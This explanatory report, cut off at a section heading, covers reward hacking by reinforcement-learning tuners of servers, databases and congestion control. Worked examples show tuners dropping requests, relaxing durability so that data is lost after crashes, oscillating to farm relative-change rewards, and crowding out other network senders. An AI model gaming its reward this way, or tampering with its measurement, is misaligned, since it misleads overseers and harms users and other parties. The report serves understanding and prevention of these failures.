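# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning that tunes live systems

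## What a learned tuner optimises, and how its reward can miss the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. It is best known from games and robots, but engineers have also applied it to the settings of running systems, such as how much memory a database sets aside for recent data, how fast a sender pushes packets into a network, what picture quality a video player requests, or how hard a cooling plant works. A learned tuner is a program that chooses such settings and improves its choices from measured results. Each setting it can change is called a knob.

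A tuner earns reward for what the operator can measure, called the proxy reward. The operator usually cares about more than that, and everything they want from the system, measured or not, is the intended goal. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in a way that works against the intended goal or fails to serve it. A precursor from economics is Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops being a good metric once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists the law among the sources of reward hacking and gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward based on how much bleach it uses, and so may pour bleach down the drain. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, some by meeting the literal terms of a task without solving it.

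### The tuning loop

A learned tuner might set the number of servers for a web service whose operator rents them by the minute. Requests wait if there are too few servers, and the operator pays for idle machines if there are too many. In each round, the tuner observes recent traffic, processor load and latency (the time between a request and its answer), then sets the number of servers. After an interval, the operator's code computes a reward from the measurements. The learning algorithm then adjusts the tuner's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action from what the tuner observes, so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.

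*A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Fuzzy Cloud Auto-Scaling* (2017) describes an early form of the same loop. The tuner estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every outcome. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one. These random actions let it find settings that nobody suggested, including bad settings that score well.

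*Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) describes a tuner for Kubernetes, software that runs copies of a program across many machines. Every 60 seconds the tuner reads 13 numbers and feeds the latest eight sets to its policy. It then sets the built-in scaler's target processor utilisation (30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent) and a multiplier on the traffic that the gateway lets in. The reward is a weighted sum, with 0.55 on latency, 0.25 on processor efficiency, 0.12 on the share of requests that succeed and 0.08 on steadiness. The learning algorithm updates the policy after each batch of steps and limits how much each update can change it.

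Nothing in this loop refers to the intended goal, which can influence the tuner only through the reward that the operator wrote down.

### An invented example: saving servers by losing requests

Suppose the operator of the web service sets a reward that subtracts one point for each server and another 20 points whenever 95th-percentile latency (the latency that 95 per cent of requests do not exceed) passes 200 milliseconds. The monitoring software records latency only when a request completes, so the calculation omits requests that the service rejects. Suppose also that 1,000 requests arrive in each interval, and that each lost request costs the operator as much as a tenth of a server. These figures, and those in the table, are invented.

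| Servers | Completed | Dropped | 95th-percentile latency, completed requests | Proxy reward | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 120 ms | −10 | −10 |
| 8 | 960 | 40 | 150 ms | −8 | −12 |
| 6 | 850 | 150 | 185 ms | −6 | −21 |
| 5 | 700 | 300 | 230 ms | −25 | −55 |

Latency stays low at six servers because the service has a fixed-length queue and refuses requests when the queue is full. Accepted requests wait no longer than a full queue takes to clear. With five servers the queue clears too slowly and the penalty applies. A tuner that starts at ten servers will sooner or later try eight at random and score −8 instead of −10. The update then makes eight more likely, and later six. Trying five scores −25, so the tuner settles at six, and the 150 lost requests never affect its score.

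Counting a dropped request as infinitely slow only partly repairs the reward. At six servers, 15 per cent of requests are then over the limit, so the 95th percentile falls among them and the reward drops to −26. At eight servers, only 4 per cent are lost, so the 95th percentile is still a completed request, and the reward stays at −8 as long as the slower completed requests take under 200 milliseconds. The repaired reward is therefore higher at eight servers than at ten, although the operator does not prefer eight.

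Shaikh and colleagues' reward includes a term for failed requests, which are those that return an error or take longer than 20 seconds. How much protection this term gives depends on its weight. If 15 per cent of requests fail, the term falls from 1 to the logarithm of 0.85, about −0.16 if the logarithm is natural. At a weight of 0.12, that lowers the reward by 0.14, about the same as a rise in average latency from 20 to 35 milliseconds. Many operators would not accept that trade-off. As another safeguard, the traffic multiplier cannot go below 1, so the tuner has no setting for refusing requests at the gateway.

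### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the question of a safe proxy into a formal one. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

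J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy and the true reward are *unhackable*, and no policy change that raises the expected proxy return can lower the expected true return. The invented service's proxy is hackable, because going from ten servers to six raises the proxy from −10 to −6 but lowers the operator's value from −10 to −21.

A reward that omits some of what matters is sometimes still unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all worth the same to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing included. Few operators could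 claim that a reward based only on latency meets this condition.

In this toy house the robot either cleans a room or does not, but a stochastic policy chooses actions by chance, so an update can shift the probabilities by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where either one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies identically.

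The reason is geometric. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy can expect to be in state s and take action a. Then J is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions, so return is linear in these visit counts. If a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to it can move the visit counts a little way in any direction that the environment permits. Let r₁ and r₂ be the components of the two reward functions along the permitted directions. If one of them is zero, that reward is constant. If they point the same way, the rewards agree on every comparison. Otherwise there is an angle θ between them, and one can take the direction

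d = r₁/‖r₁‖ − r₂/‖r₂‖.

A small step along d raises the first return in proportion to ‖r₁‖(1 − cos θ) and lowers the second in proportion to ‖r₂‖(1 − cos θ). In the invented service, moving one percentage point of probability from ten servers to six raises the expected proxy reward by 0.04 and lowers the expected value to the operator by 0.11.

The result still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones. If the set of policies is finite, however, some non-trivial unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. For an operator who limits a tuner to a few fixed configurations, the theorem therefore guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the operator's chosen reward is one. For example,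 the reward in the table is hackable even though the four server counts form a finite set.

This should worry an operator less than it may seem. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their definition counts an elaborate policy with low proxy reward and high true reward against a proxy, even though a tuner is unlikely ever to find that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that someone who knows a pair of rewards is hackable still doesn't know whether the trained policy does good or harm.

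*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a more useful definition for a tuner that keeps learning while the system runs. Under this definition, a single update induces reward hacking if the new policy has a higher return than the old one under the training reward but a lower return under the intended reward. In the invented service, the steps from ten servers to eight and from eight to six both qualify. The operator cannot compute the intended return directly, but can keep a held-back metric, a measurement of the goal that never enters the reward. A count of dropped requests would work here.

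### Five kinds of measurement gap

A measurement gap is a difference between what the proxy reward measures and what matters for the intended goal. Five kinds recur in system tuning, and one reward can have several.

The simplest way a reward can miss the goal is by leaving out something the operator cares about. Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others no weight, so a tuner may make them much worse for a tiny gain in score. Whether an omission matters depends on the workload. Shaikh and colleagues left memory out of their reward because their test program strains the processor and comes nowhere near filling the memory. They note that a memory-bound service would need a memory term.

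A reward can also include everything relevant but in the wrong proportions, a gap called *wrong weights*. Shaikh and colleagues chose their weights by trial and error, then changed each by 50 per cent in both directions to see whether the conclusions held. Their tuner beat its rivals every time. But they only rescored finished runs, so the check cannot rule out that a tuner trained on different weights would have behaved differently.

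The problem in the invented service is *cases missing from the data*. Its operator measures latency only over a sample that the tuner's own actions select, and the worse the service treats a request, the less likely that request is to appear in the sample. One coding assistant had the same kind of gap because invalid tool calls were left out of its training data.

A reward can also miss the goal because *its time window or system boundary is too narrow*. A reward computed every minute misses the customer who leaves for good after an hour of slow pages. Counting discounted future rewards helps only if a later measurement captures the damage. Similarly, a tuner rewarded only for its own service's latency may improve it by putting more load on a database that other services share.

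The last kind is *a measuring process within the agent's reach*. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract reward has to be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use this to divide reward hacking into *reward gaming* and *reward tampering*. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, as a tuner does when it drops requests to save servers. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example with the observations that feed it, the code, or the memory that holds the result. A tuner would be tampering if it rewrote the latency log.

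The line between gaming a reward and tampering with it is less firm than the names suggest. A tuner might also control the timeout after which the service abandons a request. This is an ordinary setting, but shortening it removes the slowest requests from the latency sample. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects are visible in the system's state. The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair. Gaming calls for a more accurate reward, while tampering may require securing the software and hardware behind the reward, as Leike and colleagues argue.

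A tuner can easily end up controlling part of the measure used to score it, as Shaikh and colleagues' efficiency term shows. The term gives full reward when processor use is within 10 percentage points of the target, and the tuner picks the target. Running at 30 per cent with a target of 30 therefore scores as well as running at 90 with a target of 90. The designers chose this deliberately, to keep the tuner and the built-in scaler from working against each other. On the formula alone, a tuner could keep idle capacity without losing any efficiency reward. The tests showed no sign of this. Their tuner matched the latency of KEDA, a rule-based scaler, while using 75 per cent fewer replica-steps (copies of the program running, summed over the intervals).

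*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a different scheme, by Pan and colleagues, which divides errors into misweighting, ontological and scope. Misweighting corresponds to wrong weights, and scope to a window or boundary drawn too narrowly. An ontological error uses one quantity in place of another that should express the same idea. The finer list suits running systems because missing cases and sensors the tuner can reach call for different engineering.

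### Telling a bad reward from bad learning

A tuner with a sound reward may still do harm because it learned badly. Leike and colleagues call this a reward-result gap, where the agent explored too little or its training stalled, so it did not learn the behaviour that would earn the most reward. From outside, this can look exactly like reward hacking.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, produced both in the same small simulated world. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Each ordinary step subtracts 0.1, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. Falling into a pit ends the run, normally with a penalty of 10, and the nearest pit is four steps from the start. Jueng changed the pit reward first to +5 and then to +20. In both versions, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten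 runs.

From the start, walking straight to the goal is worth 6.38, and walking to the nearest pit is worth 0.857 × R − 0.285, where R is the pit reward. The two routes are equal at R = 7.774. At R = 5 the pit is worth about 4.0, so the best policy under the edited reward still goes to the goal. The agent missed that policy because the pit was closer and ended each run before the agent could find anything better. At R = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, so the agent was right to head for it under the reward as written. Jueng therefore diagnoses an exploration failure below the threshold and a misspecified reward above it, having at first taken the R = 5 case for reward hacking as well.

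The verdict on +5 is debatable. Any positive reward for a pit is a mistake, and an update that moves the agent from aimless wandering towards the pit would probably count as hacking under the per-update definition. Jueng's test is narrower but more useful to an operator, because it checks whether better optimisation of the same reward would remove the behaviour. It would at +5, but at +20 it would only make the agent more reliable at finding pits.

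An exact solution like this is possible for 25 cells but rarely for a live system, where cruder checks can help. The operator of the invented service could replay the same traffic against every server count from one to ten and see which earns the highest reward. If the tuner stays at six servers and six earns the most, the reward is at fault, but if ten earns the most, the problem is in the learning.

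Distribution shift, a change in conditions between training and use, is another cause of failure. A tuner trained on ordinary weekdays may pick too few servers when a product launch brings ten times the traffic. Latency then passes the limit, and the proxy reward collapses along with the service. This joint fall suggests distribution shift rather than reward hacking, in which the proxy stays high while the held-back metric gets worse. The sign can mislead, though, because a change in conditions can also expose a gap in the reward that was there all along. For example, a service that never dropped a request in training may start to drop them under load, and the reward may not count them. Shaikh and colleagues built some shift into their tests, where one of the random seeds trains the tuner on 4.2 times the load it later faces.

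### Grades of evidence

The evidence for reward hacking in tuners varies greatly in strength, so this report sorts claims about it into three grades. A behaviour is *observed in deployment* when an operator or developer has reported it from a system that serves real users or runs real equipment. It is *observed in a test or simulation* when it appeared in a simulator, on a laboratory cluster or under replayed traffic. It is *inferred* when someone has derived it from a formula, a theorem or a similar case, but nobody has reported a tuner doing it.

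Jueng's pits and Shaikh and colleagues' results belong to the middle grade, even though Shaikh and colleagues used real cluster software and traffic drawn from recorded use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The idle capacity that their efficiency term would allow is inferred. Any claim about a particular tuner that rests on Skalse and colleagues' theorem is also inferred, because the theorem establishes that a harmful change of policy exists but not how likely a tuner is to make it.

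Few reports of reward hacking in deployment have been published, which may mean that it is rare or that it goes unnoticed. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people training systems on learned rewards had usually managed to avoid reward hacking with some care, and the same may be true of tuners. Amodei and colleagues thought that developers could often correct such problems without much harm, but that the problems often go undetected inside a larger system. In the invented service, an operator who watched only the reward and the latency chart would see a saving of four servers and no sign of a problem.

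## Database settings: more throughput at the price of lost data

A learned tuner can easily raise its reward on a database in ways that harm the operator. Several database settings control how thoroughly the software secures new data on disk. The less thorough settings raise throughput, the number of transactions the database completes each second, and do no visible harm until the machine crashes.

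### What happens at a commit

A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. When an application commits a transaction, the database makes the changes permanent and sends back a confirmation. Durability is the guarantee that a confirmed transaction survives a crash.

Databases keep recently used data in memory, in fixed-size blocks called pages, and memory loses its contents when the power fails. To protect changes, the database appends a short description of each one to a log and saves the log to disk before it confirms the commit. This is faster than writing every changed page to disk at each commit, because the pages are scattered across the disk. The database writes the changed pages later, in the background. After a crash, it replays the log to restore any confirmed changes missing from the data files.

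The slow step in a commit is the flush, which forces data onto storage. An ordinary write only hands data to the operating system, which may hold it in memory for a while. To flush the data, the database makes a system call such as fsync and waits for the device to report that it has finished. In *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured an average write latency of about 8.3 milliseconds on shared storage at the bank Société Générale. At that speed, a single connection that waits for one write per commit can complete at most about 120 transactions a second. Many connections can share one flush, which raises the total, but each of them still waits. A database can avoid this wait by confirming the commit before it flushes the data.

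Four settings in PostgreSQL and MySQL, two widely used open-source databases, control this protection. Those with names that begin with "innodb" belong to InnoDB, the part of MySQL that stores the data.

| Knob | Database | Effect of the safe setting | What a crash can do under the fast setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| fsync | PostgreSQL | Forces updates physically onto disk | Corrupt data beyond recovery |
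| full_page_writes | PostgreSQL | Copies a whole page to the log when it first changes after a checkpoint | Corrupt data, sometimes without any sign |
| innodb_doublewrite | MySQL | Writes each page to a separate area before its final place | Leave half-written pages that the log cannot repair |
| innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit | MySQL | Flushes the log at every commit | Lose the latest confirmed transactions |

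Both full_page_writes and innodb_doublewrite protect against a power cut during a page write, which leaves the page half old and half new. The database can correctly apply the log's short descriptions of changes only to an intact page, so it needs a complete copy of the page. At a checkpoint, all earlier changes have reached the data files, so log replay can start from there.

A crash loses only the last moments of work if innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit is relaxed, but it can corrupt the whole database if fsync is off.

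### Why OtterTune bars these knobs

OtterTune, a tuning service that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, does not adjust any of the four. In *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, Van Aken (2021) explains that if OtterTune could turn off disk writes at commit, its algorithms would learn that the database runs faster without them. The algorithms cannot measure the resulting data loss after a crash, so they cannot weigh it against the speed. Van Aken concludes that "a human has to make that value judgment".

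OtterTune tunes most knobs that set the amount of a resource, such as memory, or a policy for carrying out a task. It does not tune any knobs that set locations, such as file paths and network ports. Durability knobs are policy knobs, so a rule based on these categories would allow OtterTune to tune them, and the developers have to exclude them by name. OtterTune also limits the values of the knobs it tunes. For example, a memory setting larger than the machine's memory can crash the database, and many timeouts are safe only within a certain range.

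The practice of forbidding a tuner to change certain knobs goes back to the original research. In 2017, Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues, in *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning*, described a hand-made list of forbidden knobs for each database version, which the administrator could extend. They did not try to detect automatically which knobs could cause data loss, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

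This is the tool makers' rationale for their design. Van Aken does not report a case in which a tuner caused data loss, so the behaviour is inferred. The inference is strong because it needs just two premises, that skipping the flush is faster and that the objective measures only speed. The inference also does not depend on reinforcement learning. OtterTune's original method, which fits a statistical model to past measurements and tries the settings that look most promising, would find the same shortcut.

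Preventing the tuner from changing a setting limits how it can earn the reward without changing the reward itself. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies, so the same throughput reward can be dangerous for a tuner that controls flushing to disk and fairly safe for one that only divides up memory. The operator could instead constrain expected data loss, but would first have to estimate it.

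### Tuning a real database at Société Générale

The field study at Société Générale suggests that a tuner can be barred from changing durability knobs without losing most of the available speed. In 2020, Van Aken and colleagues ran OtterTune there on an Oracle database that tracks the bank's internal IT tickets. They copied the 1.1-terabyte database, recorded two hours of real queries, and replayed a ten-minute segment of about 230,000 queries under each trial configuration. Because the tuner worked on copies, the results count as observed in a test. The objective was to minimize DB Time, the total time Oracle spends on user requests.

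Although the bank's administrators had already tuned the starting configuration, a neural-network model that adjusted ten knobs improved DB Time by 45 per cent. A reinforcement-learning algorithm from an earlier tuner, CDBTune, improved it by more than 35 per cent with ten knobs but only 18 per cent with 40, because 150 trials were too few to optimise them all. The measurements were noisy, and DB Time could vary by a factor of four on the same virtual machine with the same configuration and workload.

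The knobs with the most impact were the sizes of two memory caches and the version of the query optimiser, none of which affects durability. Skipping flushes would probably have earned little reward on this workload, since about 91 per cent of its queries only read data. In TPC-C, an order-processing benchmark common in earlier tuning research, 46 per cent of queries write data, so a tuner that trains on it can gain more reward by relaxing durability.

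The study's time limit on replays also made some poor configurations look better than they were. Some would have taken hours to replay the ten-minute segment, so Van Aken and colleagues stopped any replay after 45 minutes. A stopped replay had used less DB Time than a complete one would have. In an invented example, a good configuration completes the segment with 6,000 seconds of DB Time, while a bad one has used 5,000 seconds at the cut-off with a quarter of the transactions done. Van Aken and colleagues corrected for this by dividing DB Time by the share of transactions completed, which gives 20,000 seconds for the bad configuration.

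Configurations that crashed partway through posed the same danger, so for each one the researchers recorded twice the worst value seen so far. Both errors come from cases missing from the data, like the dropped requests in the invented web service, and here the researchers noticed the missing cases and accounted for them. They do not report that any algorithm had learned to exploit the missing data.

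Oracle collects statistics for its query optimiser once a day. This slowed the evening runs, so the researchers disabled the task during tuning. A live database has to run it, so the trials still left out part of the load that the chosen configuration would later run under.

### Why a tuning run does not sample the loss

A short trial can miss the cost of lost data, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a database commits 1,000 transactions a second, and relaxing innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit makes it flush the log once a second instead of at every commit. In tests, this raises the maximum throughput by 50 per cent, so the operator can rent a smaller server and save $3,000 a year. But the machine loses power once every two years on average. Each power cut loses an average of half a second of commits, or 500 transactions, and each transaction costs $20 to trace and put right, so the expected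 loss is $5,000 a year.

The expected loss per year is

0.5 power cuts × 500 transactions × $20 = $5,000.

The relaxed setting therefore costs the operator $2,000 a year more than it saves. The two settings break even when a lost transaction costs $12. If the database counted only page views and each lost record cost one cent, the expected loss would be $2.50 a year, and the relaxed setting would be the right choice. The decision depends on the cost of a lost record, which no performance metric includes, so Van Aken assigns the decision to a human.

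The tuner records the gain in throughput in every trial but almost never encounters the data loss. Sessions in the field study took three to five days. If the power fails once every two years, a five-day session has a 0.7 per cent chance of including a power cut, and a ten-minute trial has a chance of roughly 1 in 105,000.

Even if a crash destroyed data during tuning, the reward would not reflect the loss. In the field study, the controller restored the database to its starting state before each replay, which erased the evidence of missing transactions. The penalty for a crash was the same whether or not data was lost. Power cuts are also as frequent under safe settings as under unsafe ones, so a penalty for crashing would not teach the tuner to prefer the safe setting.

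Longer runs therefore do not solve the problem. A tester would have to deliberately cut the power, restart the database, and count the confirmed transactions that were missing. That count could serve as a held-out metric, or as a penalty in the reward if the operator can assign a value to each loss.

### A reward that can favour slowing down

A reward can also fail when it measures the right quantity but scores changes in it. According to Van Aken and colleagues, CDBTune, a reinforcement-learning tuner for cloud databases published in 2019, calculates its reward by comparing the objective's current value with its initial and previous values. The comparison with the previous value shows whether the latest change helped, but it may also let the tuner earn reward for the same improvement repeatedly.

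Whether it does depends on how the formula combines the values. For a worked example, let T₀ be the throughput at the start, Tₜ₋₁ the throughput at the previous step and Tₜ the current throughput, and take the reward

rₜ = ((Tₜ/T₀)² − 1) × (Tₜ/Tₜ₋₁).

Suppose the database starts at 1,000 transactions a second, and the tuner has found a setting that reaches 2,500. If the tuner keeps that setting, its reward is (2.5² − 1) × 1 = 5.25 at every step. If it drops back to 1,000, its reward for that step is zero, because throughput equals its starting value. When it returns to 2,500, its reward is 5.25 × 2.5 = 13.125. Alternating between the two settings therefore gives an average reward of 6.56 per step, 25 per cent more than staying at the fast setting.

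Under this formula, alternating between the fast setting and the starting speed earns more reward in the long run than staying at the fast setting, provided the fast setting is more than twice the starting speed. A learner that discounts future rewards must also value the next step enough to give up reward now, which for the figures above requires a discount factor above two-thirds.

A reward that adds the two relative gains is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. Staying at 2,500 earns 1.5 per step, while alternating between 2,500 and 1,000 earns an average of only 1.2. But if the tuner can find a setting that slows the database to 500, alternating between 2,500 and 500 earns an average of 2.1. This happens because percentage changes do not cancel. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 is a rise of 150 per cent, but going back is a fall of only 60 per cent. Plain differences in throughput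 would sum to zero over the cycle.

These results were calculated from example formulas, not observed in CDBTune. Van Aken and colleagues also tested a variant of CDBTune's algorithm that removes the incentive. The variant's reward does not depend on the initial or previous values, and it learns only from the immediate reward, so a later gain cannot make up for a bad step. They made these changes to speed up learning.

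The flaw matters most when a tuner adjusts a live database continuously. If all steps last equally long, alternating lowers the average throughput from 2,500 to 1,750 transactions a second, even though it raises the reward. When the tuner works on a copy of the database, the operator usually installs the best configuration found, so alternating wastes trials but the operator still gets the fast setting.

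Keeping only the best configuration gives no such protection against the durability problem, because the operator installs the fastest configuration measured, even if it skips the flush.

### Durability knobs in tuners of 2025 and 2026

Several recent tuners optimise speed alone, and their papers give little detail on whether the tuners can change durability knobs. The clearest case is *L2T-Tune* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which combines tuning hints from a language model with reinforcement learning. The paper counts 266 tunable knobs in MySQL, including innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit and sync_binlog, which controls the flushing of a second log used for replication and recovery. The tuner samples 120 configurations across all 266 knobs, within bounds on their values, and then uses reinforcement learning to tune the 20 that affect performance most. The paper does not list those 20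 or mention a safeguard for durability.

L2T-Tune maximises throughput divided by 95th-percentile latency. Relaxed flushing can raise throughput and lower latency at once, and the ratio compounds the two gains. If throughput rose by 20 per cent and latency fell by 20 per cent, the score would rise by 50 per cent. The tuner's 63 input measurements include counts of log flushes and of writes to the doublewrite area, but the reward uses neither. An operator could easily check these counts, since a sharp fall in flushes per committed transaction would suggest that the tuner had relaxed durability.

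Much of the same team added a safety filter to its next tuner, *PLRTune* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A language model helps to screen the knobs, and a validation step removes some, including those that are unsafe to modify. This leaves 150 knobs for MySQL and 100 for PostgreSQL, including controls for checkpoints and logging. The paper does not define "unsafe" or list the knobs, so it is unclear whether the filter removes the durability settings. For transaction workloads, the objective is again throughput divided by latency.

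Two other tuners do not use reinforcement learning but could also raise throughput at the risk of losing data. One of them, DOT (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2025), maximises throughput on transaction workloads. Its developers excluded knobs that govern security, file paths and other matters unrelated to performance, and kept the 52 most relevant to performance, most of them InnoDB settings. The full list is in the project's code repository. Choosing knobs by their relevance to performance is a poor way to prevent data loss, because durability knobs can affect performance strongly.

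SysInsight uses language models to read the database's source code and work out what each knob does. In *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to tune 44 MySQL knobs for throughput on transaction workloads. They emphasize reliability, meaning that trial configurations should not perform worse than the default. A configuration that sped up the database by skipping flushes to disk would meet that standard. The paper does not list all 44 knobs or discuss durability.

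None of these papers reports that a tuner relaxed durability, so the risk is an inference. The experiments ran on benchmark databases filled with artificial data, where a lost transaction harms nobody. Van Aken notes that turning off innodb_doublewrite can be reasonable for a benchmark. Lost transactions could harm customers if an operator copied the winning configuration to a database that holds their data.

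Until papers publish their knob lists, operators have to check the knobs themselves, and the work grows with each release. Van Aken and colleagues found in 2017 that the number of knobs had roughly tripled in PostgreSQL and grown almost sixfold in MySQL over 15 years. SysInsight's code analysis might help, because it traces which functions each knob controls and could flag every knob connected to a flush. It would also raise false alarms, for example on innodb_log_buffer_size, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a flush function. That knob sets how much log fits in memory before the database has to write it out, and changing it need not weaken the guarantee at commit.

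Barring the four durability knobs would still leave some harm from crashes unmeasured. The sample settings that Yang and colleagues give for PLRTune include a PostgreSQL checkpoint interval of one hour. Long intervals reduce disk work in normal running but leave more log to replay after a crash, so the database may stay offline longer even though it keeps every confirmed transaction. PLRTune's transaction benchmarks run for 60 seconds and include no recovery, so the reward reflects only the reduced disk work. An operator who needs a quick restart would have to cap the interval, much as OtterTune keeps timeouts within a safe range.

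## Network congestion control: a sender's reward leaves out other senders

A learned tuner that decides how fast a computer sends data can harm other users of the network, whereas skipping a database flush puts the operator's own data at risk. Senders on a busy link compete for the same capacity, but each measures only its own traffic, so its reward can rise while someone else's download slows down. Researchers have observed this in several tests. One company has also used rewards of this kind on live traffic, with a safeguard for other people's flows.

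### Queues, lost packets and equal shares

Computers send data in packets, and a flow is a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, the surplus waits in a queue, or buffer. A growing queue delays every packet that passes through it, and a full queue discards new arrivals. The receiver acknowledges the packets that get through. The sender can use these acknowledgements to work out its throughput, the share of packets lost, and the round-trip time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement.

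A congestion controller is the program that uses these measurements to decide how fast to send. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, point out that it typically has no explicit information about the link's capacity or the traffic competing for it.

In a simple shared queue, a sender that pushes in more packets gets more of the link, so equal shares depend on the rules that the senders follow. Under the classic rule, a sender raises its rate in fixed steps until it loses a packet, then halves its rate. Suppose two such senders share a link of 10 Mbit/s, one sending at 8 and the other at 2. A loss halves their rates to 4 and 1, and both then rise equally to 6.5 and 3.5. Each loss halves the gap between them, so the next loss and recovery bring them to 5.75 and 4.25. If the first sender ignored losses and stayed at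 8, the second could never sustain more than 2.

Hand-designed rules can fail as well. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan explain in *FRCC* that the throughput of Reno, a classic controller, is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss rate. A little noise in the loss rate can make a sender badly misjudge its fair rate and starve a flow.

### The rewards of Aurora and Orca

Jay and colleagues trained a controller named Aurora, which adjusts its sending rate by up to 2.5 per cent after each short measuring interval. Its reward is

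10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss.

Throughput is measured in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as the share of sent packets that the receiver does not acknowledge. The throughput term rewards delivered data, the latency term discourages the sender from filling the queue, and the loss term discourages it from overflowing the queue. Jay and colleagues chose the weights to balance throughput against latency on their training links, which carried 100 to 500 packets per second. Each simulated link had only one sender, so Aurora never competed with other senders in training.

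Orca combines learning with CUBIC, the default controller in Linux, which cuts its rate after a loss. CUBIC makes the fine adjustments, and Orca's policy periodically resets the congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data that the sender may have in transit. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, a study of controllers under adversarial conditions, give Orca's reward as

R = (T − λL) / B_max × D.

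Here T is throughput, L is the loss rate and λ sets the penalty for loss. Dividing by B_max, the maximum available bandwidth, puts fast and slow links on the same scale. The delay factor D is 1 while the round-trip time (RTT) is at most γ times the lowest observed, RTT_min. Above that, D is γ × RTT_min / RTT. If γ were 1.25 and RTT_min were 40 milliseconds, a round-trip time of up to 50 milliseconds would not reduce the reward, and one of 100 milliseconds would halve it.

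All flows in a queue share its delays, so both rewards give a sender some reason not to overload the link. But neither reward includes other flows' throughput.

### From 5 to 8 Mbit/s

Suppose two senders, A and B, split a 10 Mbit/s link equally, with a latency of 50 milliseconds and no loss. Sender A then increases its share to 8 Mbit/s, which raises latency to 100 milliseconds and loss to 2 per cent for both. With packets of 12,000 bits, Aurora's formula gives the following rewards.

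| Sender | Reward at 5 Mbit/s each | Reward after A takes 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,117 | 6,527 | +2,410 |
| B | 4,117 | 1,527 | −2,590 |

A's throughput term rises by 2,500, and the extra delay and packet loss subtract only 90. B's reward falls by 2,590, but A's reward doesn't include that drop. Orca's formula behaves similarly. A's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if the delay stays within the allowed margin and no packets are lost.

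Adding the two senders' rewards together would not fix this. If the joint reward is linear in throughput, it is the same however the senders divide the link, since 8 + 2 equals 5 + 5. To favor an equal split, it needs either a fairness term or diminishing returns. PCC Vivace, a controller that keeps learning while it runs, raises the sending rate to the power 0.9 in its objective. Summed over both senders, that term would slightly favor the equal split, with a total of 8.51 compared with 8.36 for the unequal one.

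How much B loses depends on the size of its file. If both senders have files of 1,000 megabits, the equal split finishes both after 200 seconds. Under the unequal split, A finishes after 125 seconds. B then has the whole link and still finishes at 200 seconds. But if B's file is only 100 megabits, the unequal split makes its transfer take 50 seconds instead of 20. Zapletal and Kuipers, in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, therefore reject equal rates as the standard and call congestion control fair when no flow unnecessarily prolongs another.

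Whether A's behaviour is reward hacking depends on whose goal counts. An operator who cares only about A's speed gets what they wanted, even though B is worse off. Jay and colleagues want Aurora to coexist with other controllers, and they list fairness among its unsolved problems. By their goal, a policy that crowds out B is hacking the reward. A company that serves many customers through one link also has a selfish reason to care about B, since B may be another of its own flows.

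### What tests of the two controllers found

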